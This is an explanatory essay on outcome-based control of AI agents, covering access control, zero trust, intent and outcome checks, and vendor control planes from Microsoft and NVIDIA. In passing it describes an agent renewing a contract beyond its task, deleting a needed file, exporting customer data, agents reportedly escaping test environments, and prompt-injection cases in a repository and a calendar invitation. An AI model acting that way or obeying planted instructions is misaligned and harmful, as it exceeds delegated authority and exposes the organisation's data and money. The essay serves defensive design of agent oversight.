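# Outcome-based control for AI agents: identity, policy enforcement and observability

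## AI agents, tool calls and access control

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses its own steps towards a task. The tools are ordinary software operations, such as looking up a customer, editing a file or sending a payment. An organisation that uses an agent has to give it credentials for the systems involved, and access control then applies to the agent. Access control sets who may do what to which resource, mainly to stop people and programs from doing things they don't have permission to do. An agent can also cause harm by combining permitted actions into a result that nobody authorised. Outcome-based control is the proposal to check that outcome, either as well as the agent's permissions or instead of them.

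### From a request to a changed record

A language model produces text and cannot open a database or move money on its own. The software that turns it into an agent is called the harness, which connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment.

Suppose someone in an accounts department types "pay the approved invoices that came in this week". The harness sends this sentence to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the values the tool takes. One tool might be called `pay_invoice` and take a vendor, an amount and an invoice number. The model replies with a structured request to run `pay_invoice` with three values, such as a stationery supplier, £1,840 and invoice 2207. This request is a tool call, and it does not itself move any money. Code in the harness reads the call and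 sends it to the payment system with a credential attached. The payment system checks the credential and the values, then creates the payment. The effect of the call is that the invoice's record changes from "approved" to "paid". The payment system returns a short result to the harness, which adds it to the model's input, and the model either makes another call or writes a closing message to the user.

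OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the same loop as a multi-step conversation between an application and a model, in which the application's own code executes the calls. Because ordinary software sits between the model's request and its effect, that software can refuse a call or hold it until a person has reviewed it. The payment system, however, receives only the name of an operation, a few values and a credential. The employee's original request, the model's reasoning and the other calls made that afternoon stay in the harness unless somebody builds a way to send them along.

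Developers used to write separate code for every link between a model and a system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic presented in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, replaces those custom links with a common one. The owner of a system puts an MCP server in front of it, and the harness contains an MCP client, which fetches the server's list of tools and sends the model's calls to the server. MCP's main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

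Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. The same document recommends, but does not require, that a person should always be able to deny a call. Since July, the protocol has had no sessions to link one request to the next. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, issues an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The tool's name is now also sent in a header, so that a gateway (a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its agents' tool calls) can route and authorise calls without reading the message body. Argument values stay in the body unless the server's developer marks particular ones to be copied into headers. A gateway that reads only the standard headers can therefore detect that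 an agent is requesting a payment, but not the recipient or the amount.

### Identity, permission and the checkpoint

Access control has two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request. A person might prove their identity with a password and a code from a phone, while a program might use a cryptographic key. Authorisation then determines whether that person or program may perform the requested action. A requester can pass the first step and fail the second, as when an employee's genuine badge does not open the server room.

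Much of the vocabulary of access control goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder collected the design principles they had found useful in building secure systems. They define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which also makes it the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, an organisation, a service or an agent. They define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. Their best-known principle is least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. To apply it, whoever grants the privileges has to know in advance what the job will require.

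A large organisation cannot write access rules for each employee, so it assigns permissions by role or by attributes. Under a role-based system, every accounts-payable clerk gets the same permissions and loses them on moving to another department. Attributes are facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the user's behaviour is consistent. Attributes allow fairly specific rules, such as one that lets clerks pay vendors on the approved list up to £5,000 at a time, from a company laptop, on working days. However, that rule does not specify which invoices a clerk is supposed to pay on a given day.

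Where a check takes place matters as much as what the rule contains. Companies traditionally defended the edge of their network, and anyone who got past it could reach a great deal inside. Zero trust drops this reliance on location. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the standard NIST account, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker is already on the network and argue that each request for a resource should be approved separately. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point, which sits in the request's path, lets it through or blocks it. The decision point has two parts. The policy engine makes and logs the decision, and the policy administrator tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection and issues any credential the session needs. These instructions travel over a control plane, separate from the channels that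 carry application data.

They compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens past that point, so it makes sense to keep the trusted area small by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.

An agent fits easily into this scheme because it already covers applications and other non-human requesters. Rose and colleagues ask for the least privileges "needed to complete the task", but in their account the policy engine receives information mostly about the requester, the device, the resource and the surroundings. An organisation could add the task as another attribute, but someone would have to describe it in a form the policy engine can read, which most office work has never required.

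### The assumption that an agent breaks

Organisations have managed without such descriptions because permissions were never the only limit on what people and programs did. A payment system that lets a clerk pay any approved vendor up to £5,000 at a time would also let her pay the same vendor every hour until the account is empty. She doesn't, because she knows what the payments are for and asks someone when a bill looks odd. A payment program with the same permission runs only the branches that its developers wrote. In both cases the permission allows more than the work requires, and the clerk's judgement or the program's code limits how it is used. Ordinary access control therefore relies on the holder of a permission following a known job or a fixed program.

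The assumption was always an idealisation. Employees embezzle and attackers take over programs, which is why zero trust presumes an intruder. With an agent, however, the assumption can fail without an intruder, because the agent has no fixed program and only a loose equivalent of a job. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute the difference to how the sequence of operations is determined. In conventional distributed software, developers specify in the code which component calls which, and they keep the controlling logic separate from untrusted data. An agent assembles its sequence while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

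The plan is therefore often incomplete when the agent receives its authority, since the agent may discover what it needs only after reading an intermediate result. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans may produce an adequate report, but the second discloses data to another party, and a person who asks for a report has not agreed to that just by asking. This undermines least privilege, because the smallest set of privileges for the job depends on which plan the agent picks. An administrator who grants exactly what the outside-service plan requires has still granted more than the task needs.

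Attackers can also exploit the mixing of instructions with other material. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working, such as a web page, email or file, so that the agent acts on them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains text instructing it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions can. The attacker in this example needs no password, because the agent already holds the credentials. OpenAI therefore calls instructions alone a weak defence and wants the repository's own rules to block the change.

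### The invoice agent and the lapsing subscription

The same OpenAI guide describes a more awkward case than prompt injection, in which there is no attacker. An agent that processes a company's invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be one that the agent is allowed to pay, and the amount may be within its limit. OpenAI says the renewal should still fall outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences for the company.

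OpenAI sets the agent beside an employee and a conventional program doing the same work:

| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice arrives | Reviews it and submits it | Checks it against fixed rules and processes it | Works out what the request means and handles it with approved tools |
| A subscription is about to lapse | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards | Halts, since its rules do not cover a renewal | May conclude that renewing helps the task and try to pay |
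| The limit comes from | An approval policy tied to the role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, with independent approval for anything beyond it |

The case is hypothetical, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often an agent would behave like this. The comparison also makes the employee and the payment program look a little more restrained than they are. Plenty of employees have renewed a subscription because it was about to run out and nobody was around to ask. A payment program stops at the renewal only if its rules can tell a renewal from a bill. If the signing company sends an ordinary-looking invoice, and the rules require only an approved vendor and an amount below the limit, the program will pay it. I would not rely much on the table as a description of how offices work, but it is useful for separating the sources of restraint. The program acts only on the payment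 requests it receives, while the agent may notice the expiry date by itself, work out that its own task depends on the service, and look for a way to pay.

If the signing service is necessary for processing invoices, it is reasonable for the agent to renew it, because doing so serves the goal it was given. An assistant who let the service lapse might well be criticised. But the goal is different from the task scope, which is what the company asked and authorised the agent to do on this occasion. That scope included paying invoices but not committing the company to a further term with a supplier, however helpful that might be.

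The renewal passes all the checks described above. The agent is the one it claims to be, so authentication succeeds, and its role includes making payments. The vendor is approved, the amount is permitted and the machine is healthy. A policy decision point that applies these rules correctly will therefore approve the request. OpenAI attributes the gap in these checks to the difference between permitting a payment and authorising the business commitment that comes with it. It recommends letting routine invoices through and sending any new commitment to an independent approver. This requires the system to recognise a new commitment. A tool call like the one for the stationery invoice contains a vendor, an amount and a reference number, and these values can be the same whether the payment settles last month's bill or binds the company for another year.

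## Permissions, actions and outcomes as objects of control

The subscription renewal passes because nothing in the request separates a new contract from an old bill. A check can use only the information it receives, so it makes sense to classify checks on agents by their inputs. Five kinds cover most of what vendors and researchers propose. Each is a function that returns "allow", "deny" or "refer to a person":

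| Check | Function | Result for the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | `permission(principal, operation, resource)` | Allow: the invoice agent may create payments |
| Action | `action(call arguments, context)` | Allow: the vendor, amount and time are all acceptable |
| Sequence | `sequence(history, next call)` | Deny only if a rule ties each payment to an approved invoice |
| Intent | `intent(purpose, next call)` | Depends on who stated the purpose, and how narrowly |
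| Outcome | `outcome(state before, state after, task)` | Deny, provided that the state includes contracts |

The permission check returns the same result for every payment the agent attempts, because the agent, the operation and the payment system stay the same. An action check also evaluates the values in the call and the circumstances of the call. In an example from Cisco, the networking and security company, an agent may pay only approved vendors, within set amounts and during set hours. The renewal meets all three conditions if the signing company is an approved vendor and the agent pays during the set hours.

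A sequence check also considers the record of what the agent has done so far. Suppose the agent reads the expiry date on an account page and then calls `pay_invoice` without opening an approved invoice in between. A rule requiring the agent to retrieve a matching invoice before every payment would stop the call, but a rule against data theft would not, so someone has to have foreseen the pattern. The record also has to be complete, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, such checks enforce dependencies between calls only when the monitor observes those calls.

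### Whose intent?

An intent check compares the call with a purpose. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing delegation between agents, distinguishes whether a principal may do something from whether the action is relevant to the declared task. The person who starts the session declares the task in advance, and the model has no part in writing the declaration. The system also verifies that the declared resources *R′* and action types *A′* fall within the sets *R* and *A* that the existing permissions cover (*R′ ⊆ R* and *A′ ⊆ A*), so declaring an intent can only narrow what the agent may do.

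How much the declaration restricts the agent depends on its wording. A declaration limited to this week's approved invoices would block the renewal, but one that covered "keeping invoice processing running" might not. Relevance is a weak test here, since the agent attempts the renewal because it is relevant to invoice processing. Zhou and Zhang make this point about Task Shield, a system that tests whether each step contributes to the user's task. They call its test a criterion of relevance, not an independent grant of authority.

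Researchers also disagree about whose purpose counts. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the user and defines intent by the content of a request, because software cannot observe a mental state. Expressed intent is what the user typed, inferred intent is what a classifier or parser derives from it, and authorised intent is the part that existing policy permits. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) takes the trusted purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, and the system checks the user's objective against these three sources. This broader definition suits the renewal better. The employee who asked for the invoices to be paid never mentioned contracts, but the agent's role description can require it to escalate new commitments.

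### Completing a task and staying within it

An outcome check compares the state before the agent's work with the state after it, and tests the difference against the task. Write Δ for the set of changes. The task implies some changes that must happen and a larger set that may happen, which gives two separate tests:

- completion: *required changes ⊆ Δ*
- authorisation: *Δ ⊆ allowed changes*

An agent that pays every approved invoice but also renews the subscription passes the completion test and fails the authorisation test. Most people who say that an agent "got the right outcome" mean that it completed the task. Zhou and Zhang warn that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority the user delegated to it. Outcome-based control depends on testing both.

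The authorisation test works on the renewal only if the state includes contracts. Before the agent started, the company's commitment to the signing service was due to end this month, and now it runs for another year. A check of the payment ledger alone would show one more payment to an approved vendor, and perhaps that no approved invoice matches it. If an employee had already entered the renewal notice as an approved invoice, there would be no mismatch to find. Recognising a new commitment is therefore still difficult with an outcome check, but the difficulty lies in the company's records rather than the tool call. That helps if the company keeps a register of contracts, but very little otherwise.

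### Predicted, observed and later outcomes

"Outcome" can mean three things, depending on the time. The commit is the moment when an effect becomes real in the affected system. Before the commit, an outcome is a prediction, for example that a call will pay the vendor and extend the contract. After the commit, it is a state that somebody can look up, such as a new end date in the vendor's system. Months later, it is the consequences in the world, such as a dispute over the notice period or a year of paying for unused software.

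Only a check on the predicted outcome can prevent the effect, and the check is only as reliable as the prediction. Zhou and Zhang suggest describing each operation in an effect contract, which lists the resources the operation may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make to external systems. The check misses any effect the contract omits, and it blocks legitimate work if the contract lists an effect that can't occur. Descriptions also go out of date. *Matoi* (2026), a paper on when an old analysis of consequences still holds, gives the example of a customer-support operation that issues a refund, retrieves a document and starts a notification. A configuration update adds a data export without changing the operation's name. If the company reuses its earlier approval, it allows a disclosure that nobody assessed.

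The observed state does not depend on a forecast, but it arrives late and can be incomplete. When a purchase request times out, the purchase may or may not have gone through, and Zhou and Zhang advise keeping the request marked as unresolved until the service confirms what happened. A call may also schedule something for next week, which a comparison made today will miss. Once the effect has occurred, the remaining remedy is compensation, a later action that offsets it, such as a refund.

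No check made during the task or just after it can detect later consequences. These consequences are useful for judging whether the limits were sensible, but they do not establish whether the agent stayed within its task scope, because the company may be glad of the renewal even though it never authorised it.

### A deleted file and a customer export

These definitions are somewhat hard to apply in two small cases. In one, someone asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes a spreadsheet that a colleague still uses. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the file's path is inside the folder. The company has last night's backup, which satisfies a sequence rule requiring a backup before any deletion. Deleting files is also clearly relevant to tidying. An outcome check detects that the spreadsheet is missing and has to determine whether the task allowed its removal.

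The backup makes it possible to compensate for the deletion, but the deletion is still unauthorised, and restoring last night's version loses any edits made this morning. If there were no edits, a comparison of the first and last states shows no change, although the colleague went without the file for an hour. An outcome check therefore needs a record of the effects in between as well as the first and last states. OpenAI recommends rating the severity of an incident by what changed and what remains active. On that basis a quickly restored file ranks low, and the company can still record the deletion as unauthorised.

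The other case is a customer export. An agent is permitted to read customer records and to email people outside the company. It reads 4,000 records, saves them to a file and emails the file to an outside address. The read and the email both pass the permission check. An action check on the email may have access only to the recipient and the attachment's name. A sequence check can stop the export with a rule against sending anything outside the company after reading customer data, but the same rule would stop the agent from sending one customer a copy of her own record.

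The authorisation test fails here because the disclosure leaves the customer database unchanged, so a state made up only of the company's own records would not show it. The state also has to include who has received which data, which is why the definition of an outcome covers disclosures and commitments as well as changed records. Observing the outcome is also too late to prevent the disclosure, and nobody can recall data that a recipient already holds.

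The export also shows why actions and effects are different objects of control. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes contracts for combining agent controls, defines two actions *a* and *a′* as effect-equivalent when *Effects(a) = Effects(a′)*, however different they look. The same customer file could leave by email, through a browser, from a command line or through another agent. A rule on the effect has to cover all these routes, while a rule on the email tool covers only one. The proposal deliberately does not attempt to prove that the user intended a sensible task.

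### How much an agent can complete before the next decision

The five checks apply to particular pieces of work. A company about to deploy an agent also wants to know how much harm the agent could do, and OpenAI offers three measures for this. The reachable surface covers everything open to the agent: which data and systems it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the company enforces its controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before it must wait for another independent decision.

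OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records, and the data could still leave by any other permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both the data the agent can access and its outward effects.

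Maximum completed effect is the most useful of these measures for outcome-based control because it captures the combined effect of an agent's actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to pay any approved vendor up to £5,000 at a time. If it makes forty payments between Friday evening and Monday morning, when nobody reviews them, the completed effect can reach £200,000. A rule that refers a payment to a person if it would take the running total above £10,000 lowers the maximum to £10,000 without changing the £5,000 limit on each payment.

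The figure also depends on what the company counts. Renewing a twelve-month subscription at £300 a month costs £300 on the day of renewal but commits the company to £3,600. OpenAI also does not define "independent decision" exactly. An automatic limit that passes every payment below £5,000 is independent of the agent, but it would be odd to treat each pass as a fresh decision about whether the weekend's payments make sense together.

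### Action control, outcome control and intent-based access control

Vendors and researchers do not use these terms consistently. The Non-Human Identity Management Group (NHIMG) publishes guidance on the identities that software uses. Its glossary entry *Outcome Control* defines the term as governing an agent by the action it is attempting, and not only by its identity. The entry notes that definitions vary across vendors and that no single standard governs the term. Two of its examples are action checks, in which a support agent needs a reviewer's approval for refunds above a threshold and a procurement agent cannot submit an order above its delegated amount. Another example, in which the control stops an export that would contain secrets, is closer to a check on a predicted outcome. None of the examples compares the state before the action with the state after it.

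"Action control" is an equally loose term. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco's warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports an interview with Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, at the RSAC security conference in March. The article paraphrases him as saying that zero trust must evolve from access control to action control, because a wrong action may be irreversible. The outlet discloses that its video arm is a paid media partner of the conference. Where the article quotes him directly, Patel asks for permissions granted just in time and only for the scope required. These are still permissions, though narrower and shorter-lived. His own post for the conference, Cisco's *Reimagining security for the agentic workforce*, treats protecting the world from agents as a problem of identity and access.

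Cisco does use the phrase elsewhere. A post by Prabhat Singh, a senior vice-president of engineering at Cisco, sets out five questions for its planned Agent Gateway to answer: who the agent is, what it wants to access, whether policy allows the action, which credential applies and what happened. In Singh's example, an agent may "fetch" from a code repository but not "create_file" in it. This check takes the same inputs as an ordinary permission check: a principal, an operation and a resource. To answer "what happened?", the gateway would produce an audit event with the agent's identity, the resource, the verdict, the credential reference and the route, but not the resulting state of the repository.

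Other writers prefer the term "intent-based access control", but they mean different things by it. Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, wants a system to check which task the agent has declared, whether its actions so far match the expected pattern for that task, and whether the requested permission is the minimum needed. His example is a large retailer whose agent had legitimate access to transaction records and a staging ledger, but chained the two in a way that badly disrupted the company's reconciliation. He doesn't name the retailer or say exactly what the agent did, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* uses the term more narrowly, for permissions that depend on the purpose of an action. For example, an agent may read personal data to resolve a support ticket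 but not to train a model.

Two papers define their categories by results. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups tools by consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. A user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" once for each category, and the rule applies across tools. The labels describe what a tool can do, so they are available before a call but do not record what a particular call did. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which compares agent products with different tools and workflows, specifies each outcome by its protected result, so different mechanisms that achieve that result count as the same outcome. A similar-looking action does not count if the specification ties the result to a particular identity or session.

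Zhou and Zhang go further and define agent access control as determining which effects a workflow is authorised to produce. They treat a permission as one unit of policy and add the grant, which passes part of the user's authority to the agent for a task, and the approval, by which a user or reviewer confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. On this definition, outcome-based control is compatible with access control, which has always aimed to allow only authorised effects. The definition is attractive, but it describes what a system should achieve and leaves open which inputs its checks need. Those inputs are more useful than the name for comparing products.

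### Behaviour and output in organisation theory

Managers of people faced a similar choice long before AI agents existed. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the parts division of a large company. Its 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different items a year, and its warehouse employed about 1,400 people. Warehouse foremen watched how people picked and packed, asked why they worked in a particular way and checked each worker's output at the end of the day. Purchasing managers mostly had to compare a buyer's decisions with the prices competing suppliers had quoted.

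Ouchi argues that an organisation can measure either what people do or what results from it. Which of these suits a job depends on how well the organisation understands the process and how well it can measure the output. He gives four cases:

| Work | Process understood? | Output measurable? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin-can plant | Yes | Poorly | Watch the behaviour |
| Fashion boutique | No | Yes | Measure sales, margins and markdowns |
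| Apollo moon programme | Yes | Yes | Either is possible; behaviour, because one failure costs too much |
| Research laboratory | No | Poorly, perhaps only after decades | Careful selection and shared values |

In *Control*, Eisenhardt (1985) combined this scheme with agency theory, the economic study of how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Measuring behaviour costs money, and paying by results shifts risk onto the worker, because results don't depend only on effort. She tested the combined theory on 54 specialty shops in a Californian shopping centre, treating salaries and hourly pay as control of behaviour and commission as control of outcomes. Shops whose sales staff gave customers more individual service, which is hard to reduce to a routine, were more likely to pay commission. Individual service was the strongest predictor of how a shop paid its staff, and uncertainty about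 results was the weakest. The model classified 45 of the 54 shops correctly, while guessing that every shop paid a salary or hourly rate would have been right for 33. She warned against generalising far from one narrow setting.

Researchers also disagree about whether one form of control can replace the other. Ouchi and Maguire's *Organizational Control: Two Functions* (1975), which studied employees across five levels of hierarchy, found that the two were independent and not substitutes. Eisenhardt found some substitution, with small chains supervising their staff more closely because commission was expensive for them to administer.

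The analogy with AI agents is helpful up to a point. Commission works because a salesperson wants the money and accepts some risk to get it. An AI agent earns no commission, and OpenAI holds whoever deployed it responsible for the outcome. Outcome control of an agent therefore has to work by blocking effects, offsetting them or informing someone. In these studies, output also means performance, which is closer to the completion test than to the authorisation test. Managers in Ouchi's purchasing department could judge decisions by cost, but a buyer who took a bribe and still got the lowest price would have passed that test. The supervisor also strictly forbade gifts from suppliers.

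Ouchi's reason for controlling behaviour in the Apollo programme applies most directly to agents. Mission control could have judged success by whether the capsule came back, but by then it would have been too late to correct a failure. The customer export poses the same problem on a much smaller scale, so the company has to intervene before the commit. However, Apollo's planners could specify every step in advance, which a company cannot do if it lets an agent choose its own steps.

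## What a central control plane does

To stop a payment or an export before it goes through, an organisation needs software that receives the agent's request and can refuse it. A company with one agent can build this into the harness, but a company with dozens of agents from different teams and suppliers has to add the same rule to every harness and update every copy when the rule changes. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the launch post for a policy tool, describes customers whose rules were scattered across prompts, application code and framework-specific extension points. Their security teams had no single place to write or audit policy. Microsoft and other vendors now offer a central control plane for this purpose.

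A central control plane registers agents, sets their policy and collects records of what they did. As in zero trust, it is separate from the data plane, where the work happens. For agents, the data plane contains the harness, the model, the MCP servers and the payment system.

*Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, from the research firm Forrester, argues for keeping this oversight outside both the tools that build agents and the tools that arrange them into business processes, so that people can still intervene when an agent or the software running it misbehaves. It gives the example of Airbnb, where guardrails outside the service under test automatically halt an experiment if its metrics drift too far.

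### The parts

The agent registry is an inventory of agents, where an entry might list an invoice agent, the accounts manager responsible for it, the harness it runs in and the tools it may use. The identity service issues the agent its own credentials, so an auditor can trace a payment to that agent rather than to an account shared by several programs.

The policy store holds the rules, and the policy decision point applies them to each request. Keeping old versions of the rules also helps, because a payment that breaks today's rule may have complied with the one in force in March. The gateway then enforces the decision. It is technically part of the data plane, because tool calls pass through it, but it depends on the control plane for the decisions it enforces.

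The record store collects what the other parts report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends recording the task, the chain of authority behind each tool call, the call's inputs and outputs, and the policy decision. It also recommends keeping these records where the agent cannot alter them, since an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

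An operator also needs a way to stop an agent. The gentlest way is to have the gateway refuse the agent's calls. Revoking the agent's credential also blocks calls that bypass the gateway, provided that the receiving system checks for revocation. If that isn't enough, the operator can shut down the process or cut its network connection. None of these measures can recall a payment already in the bank's queue. According to Surapani and colleagues, nobody has yet solved how to extend a revocation to sub-agents, cached data and pending calls.

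### One payment request

Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay the stationery supplier £1,840, and the company routes its tool calls through a gateway:

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registry | Already holds the agent's entry, with its owner and approved tools |
| 2 | Identity service | Issues a short-lived credential for the session |
| 3 | Harness | Sends the model's `pay_invoice` call to the gateway |
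| 4 | Gateway | Holds the call, verifies the credential and requests a decision |
| 5 | Policy decision point | Fetches the rule from the policy store, compares the vendor and amount with it, and returns "allow" |
| 6 | Gateway | Forwards the call to the payment system |
| 7 | Payment system | Runs its own checks and creates the payment, which is the commit |
| 8 | Record store | Receives the agent's identity, the rule's version, the decision and the payment system's reply |

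If an operator suspends the agent before step 6, the gateway refuses the call, which stops the payment. After step 7, the company has to ask for its money back.

The subscription renewal would still pass, but the company now has one place to add the missing information. If the decision point could look up contracts in a register at step 5, the check would apply to every agent that pays through the gateway.

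### Where to enforce

A gateway is one of six places where Surapani and colleagues consider putting an enforcement point. The others are beside the model, in the software that coordinates the agents, in a wrapper around a tool, at the operating system boundary, and in the service that owns the resource. Checks closer to the resource are harder to bypass but have access to less of the task, and may receive little more than a credential and an operation.

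In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A guard beside the model can block the email, but it has no record that the request came from an invitation unless other software tracks this, and a sub-agent that calls the email tool directly bypasses the guard. A wrapper around the email tool can require internal recipients, but it cannot distinguish this message from one the user asked for. A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and an external address, so it has to allow all external mail or none.

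Refusing this message for the right reason requires a check in the coordinating software that uses a record of where each piece of text came from, but only a check at the email service can catch a call that bypasses that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers, so a central control plane has to supply policy to several enforcement points, not just one gateway.

### Microsoft's inventory and policy runtime

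Microsoft's Agent 365 covers inventory and administration, while its Agent Governance Toolkit covers decisions made while an agent runs. Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 with five functions: registry, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security. The new registry brings together agents that were previously spread across several portals, according to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*. Microsoft's conference presentation *Agent 365* gives 1 May 2026 as its general availability date.

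Although the control plane is central, several teams administer it. In Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*, Entra administrators protect agents' identities and access, Defender administrators deal with threats, and Purview administrators manage the data that agents use and create. Microsoft 365 administrators are also involved. These teams already do this work for human users.

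The policy layer of the Agent Governance Toolkit is the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which calls the software running the agent the "host". The host is the enforcement point, and the specification's runtime is the decision point. A developer writes a manifest, a file that attaches policies to any of eight moments: startup, user input, before and after the model responds, before and after a tool call, final output and shutdown. At each moment, the host sends the runtime a snapshot of the current state and gets back a decision. Microsoft's documentation lists five possible decisions: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, or transform, for instance by redacting text. The decision defaults to deny if the runtime fails.

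The runtime keeps no state between calls, so the snapshot must include any information about earlier tool calls, approvals or sensitive data that a policy depends on. Microsoft's launch post gives the example of a credential for the messaging service Slack, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A policy can account for this risk only if the host has recorded that the agent read the document and reports it in the snapshot.

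Likewise, a policy could catch the renewal only if the host included the company's contracts in the snapshot. The check after a tool call comes too late to stop the renewal, though it can still keep a result from reaching the model.

### NVIDIA's sandbox and hardware watchdog

NVIDIA's approach starts with containing agents. On 28 September, NVIDIA (2026) presented its Open Agent Safety Platform as a reference for monitoring agents "in silicon". The platform combines a program called OpenShell with a hardware design called Sentry. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), NVIDIA said it developed the platform partly in response to reports of agents escaping test environments.

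OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the agent can reach the network only through a supervisor. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* adds that each sandbox has its own supervisor, which checks outgoing requests against policy. The agent can use outside services without holding the credentials for them.

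Sentry is optional and runs on a separate processor between the agent and its model. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, and that agents cannot tamper with its records because they cannot reach the processor. HotHardware notes that NVIDIA has given few details of how the detection works, and that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

NVIDIA has tested OpenShell against agents that tried to get write access to a protected code repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents wrote nothing to the repository. This is good evidence for having a second, mechanical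 check behind an AI reviewer, although it comes from NVIDIA and covers about nine hours. Write access is also something a permission can forbid exactly, so the test doesn't show whether OpenShell would stop an agent that is allowed to write to the repository from making an unwanted change.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a separate design that relies more on people. It moves agents from employees' devices into managed workspaces, blocks network connections by default and requires human approval for every action that changes state. A person would have to review both the subscription renewal and every stationery invoice. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start approving them mechanically.

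### What cloud access management does not capture

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run access management for the programs on their clouds, and Surapani and colleagues regard these systems as the closest thing in use to a check on every tool call. Amazon's can limit which groups of actions an agent may invoke, Google's ties credentials to particular tools, and Microsoft's gives each program an identity with a role. They find four things missing:

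- The credential does not show which task justifies the call.
- The receiving service gets the agent's identity but not the limits set by the person it works for.
- Permissions cover operations in software, and cannot express a limit that someone stated in ordinary language.
- The check does not consider whether a call is safe after what the agent has already read or written.

The review derives seven requirements from such failures and applies them to existing designs. One is an MCP server that uses OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for delegated access, within a single organisation. Another is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service. The ratings rest on specifications and official documentation, not on tests of live systems:

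| Requirement | Meaning | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | A verified chain of principals stands behind each call | Partial | Substantial |
| R2 Explicit delegation | Authority has stated operations, recipients, duration and purpose | Substantial | Partial |
| R3 Monotonic attenuation | Nobody passes on more authority than they received | None | None |
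| R4 Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining permitted reads | None | None |
| R5 Temporal validity | Authority expires, and ends when the task does | Substantial | Substantial |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | An independent control can block each call | Substantial | Substantial |
| R7 Audit | Records resist tampering and lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial |

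A third design, in which an agent in one organisation passes work to an agent in another, rates "none" on all seven. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation of this design, so they assembled it for illustration.

Bedrock is rated "substantial" for attributability because every call can be traced to a verified service role. But the calls can't be traced to the person behind the task, and attributability explicitly requires more than a valid credential. The MCP design has the same gap and is rated only "partial", so I would treat the two as closer than the table suggests. The explanation for the shared weaknesses, that components pass each other a credential with no description of the task, is more convincing than the individual ratings.

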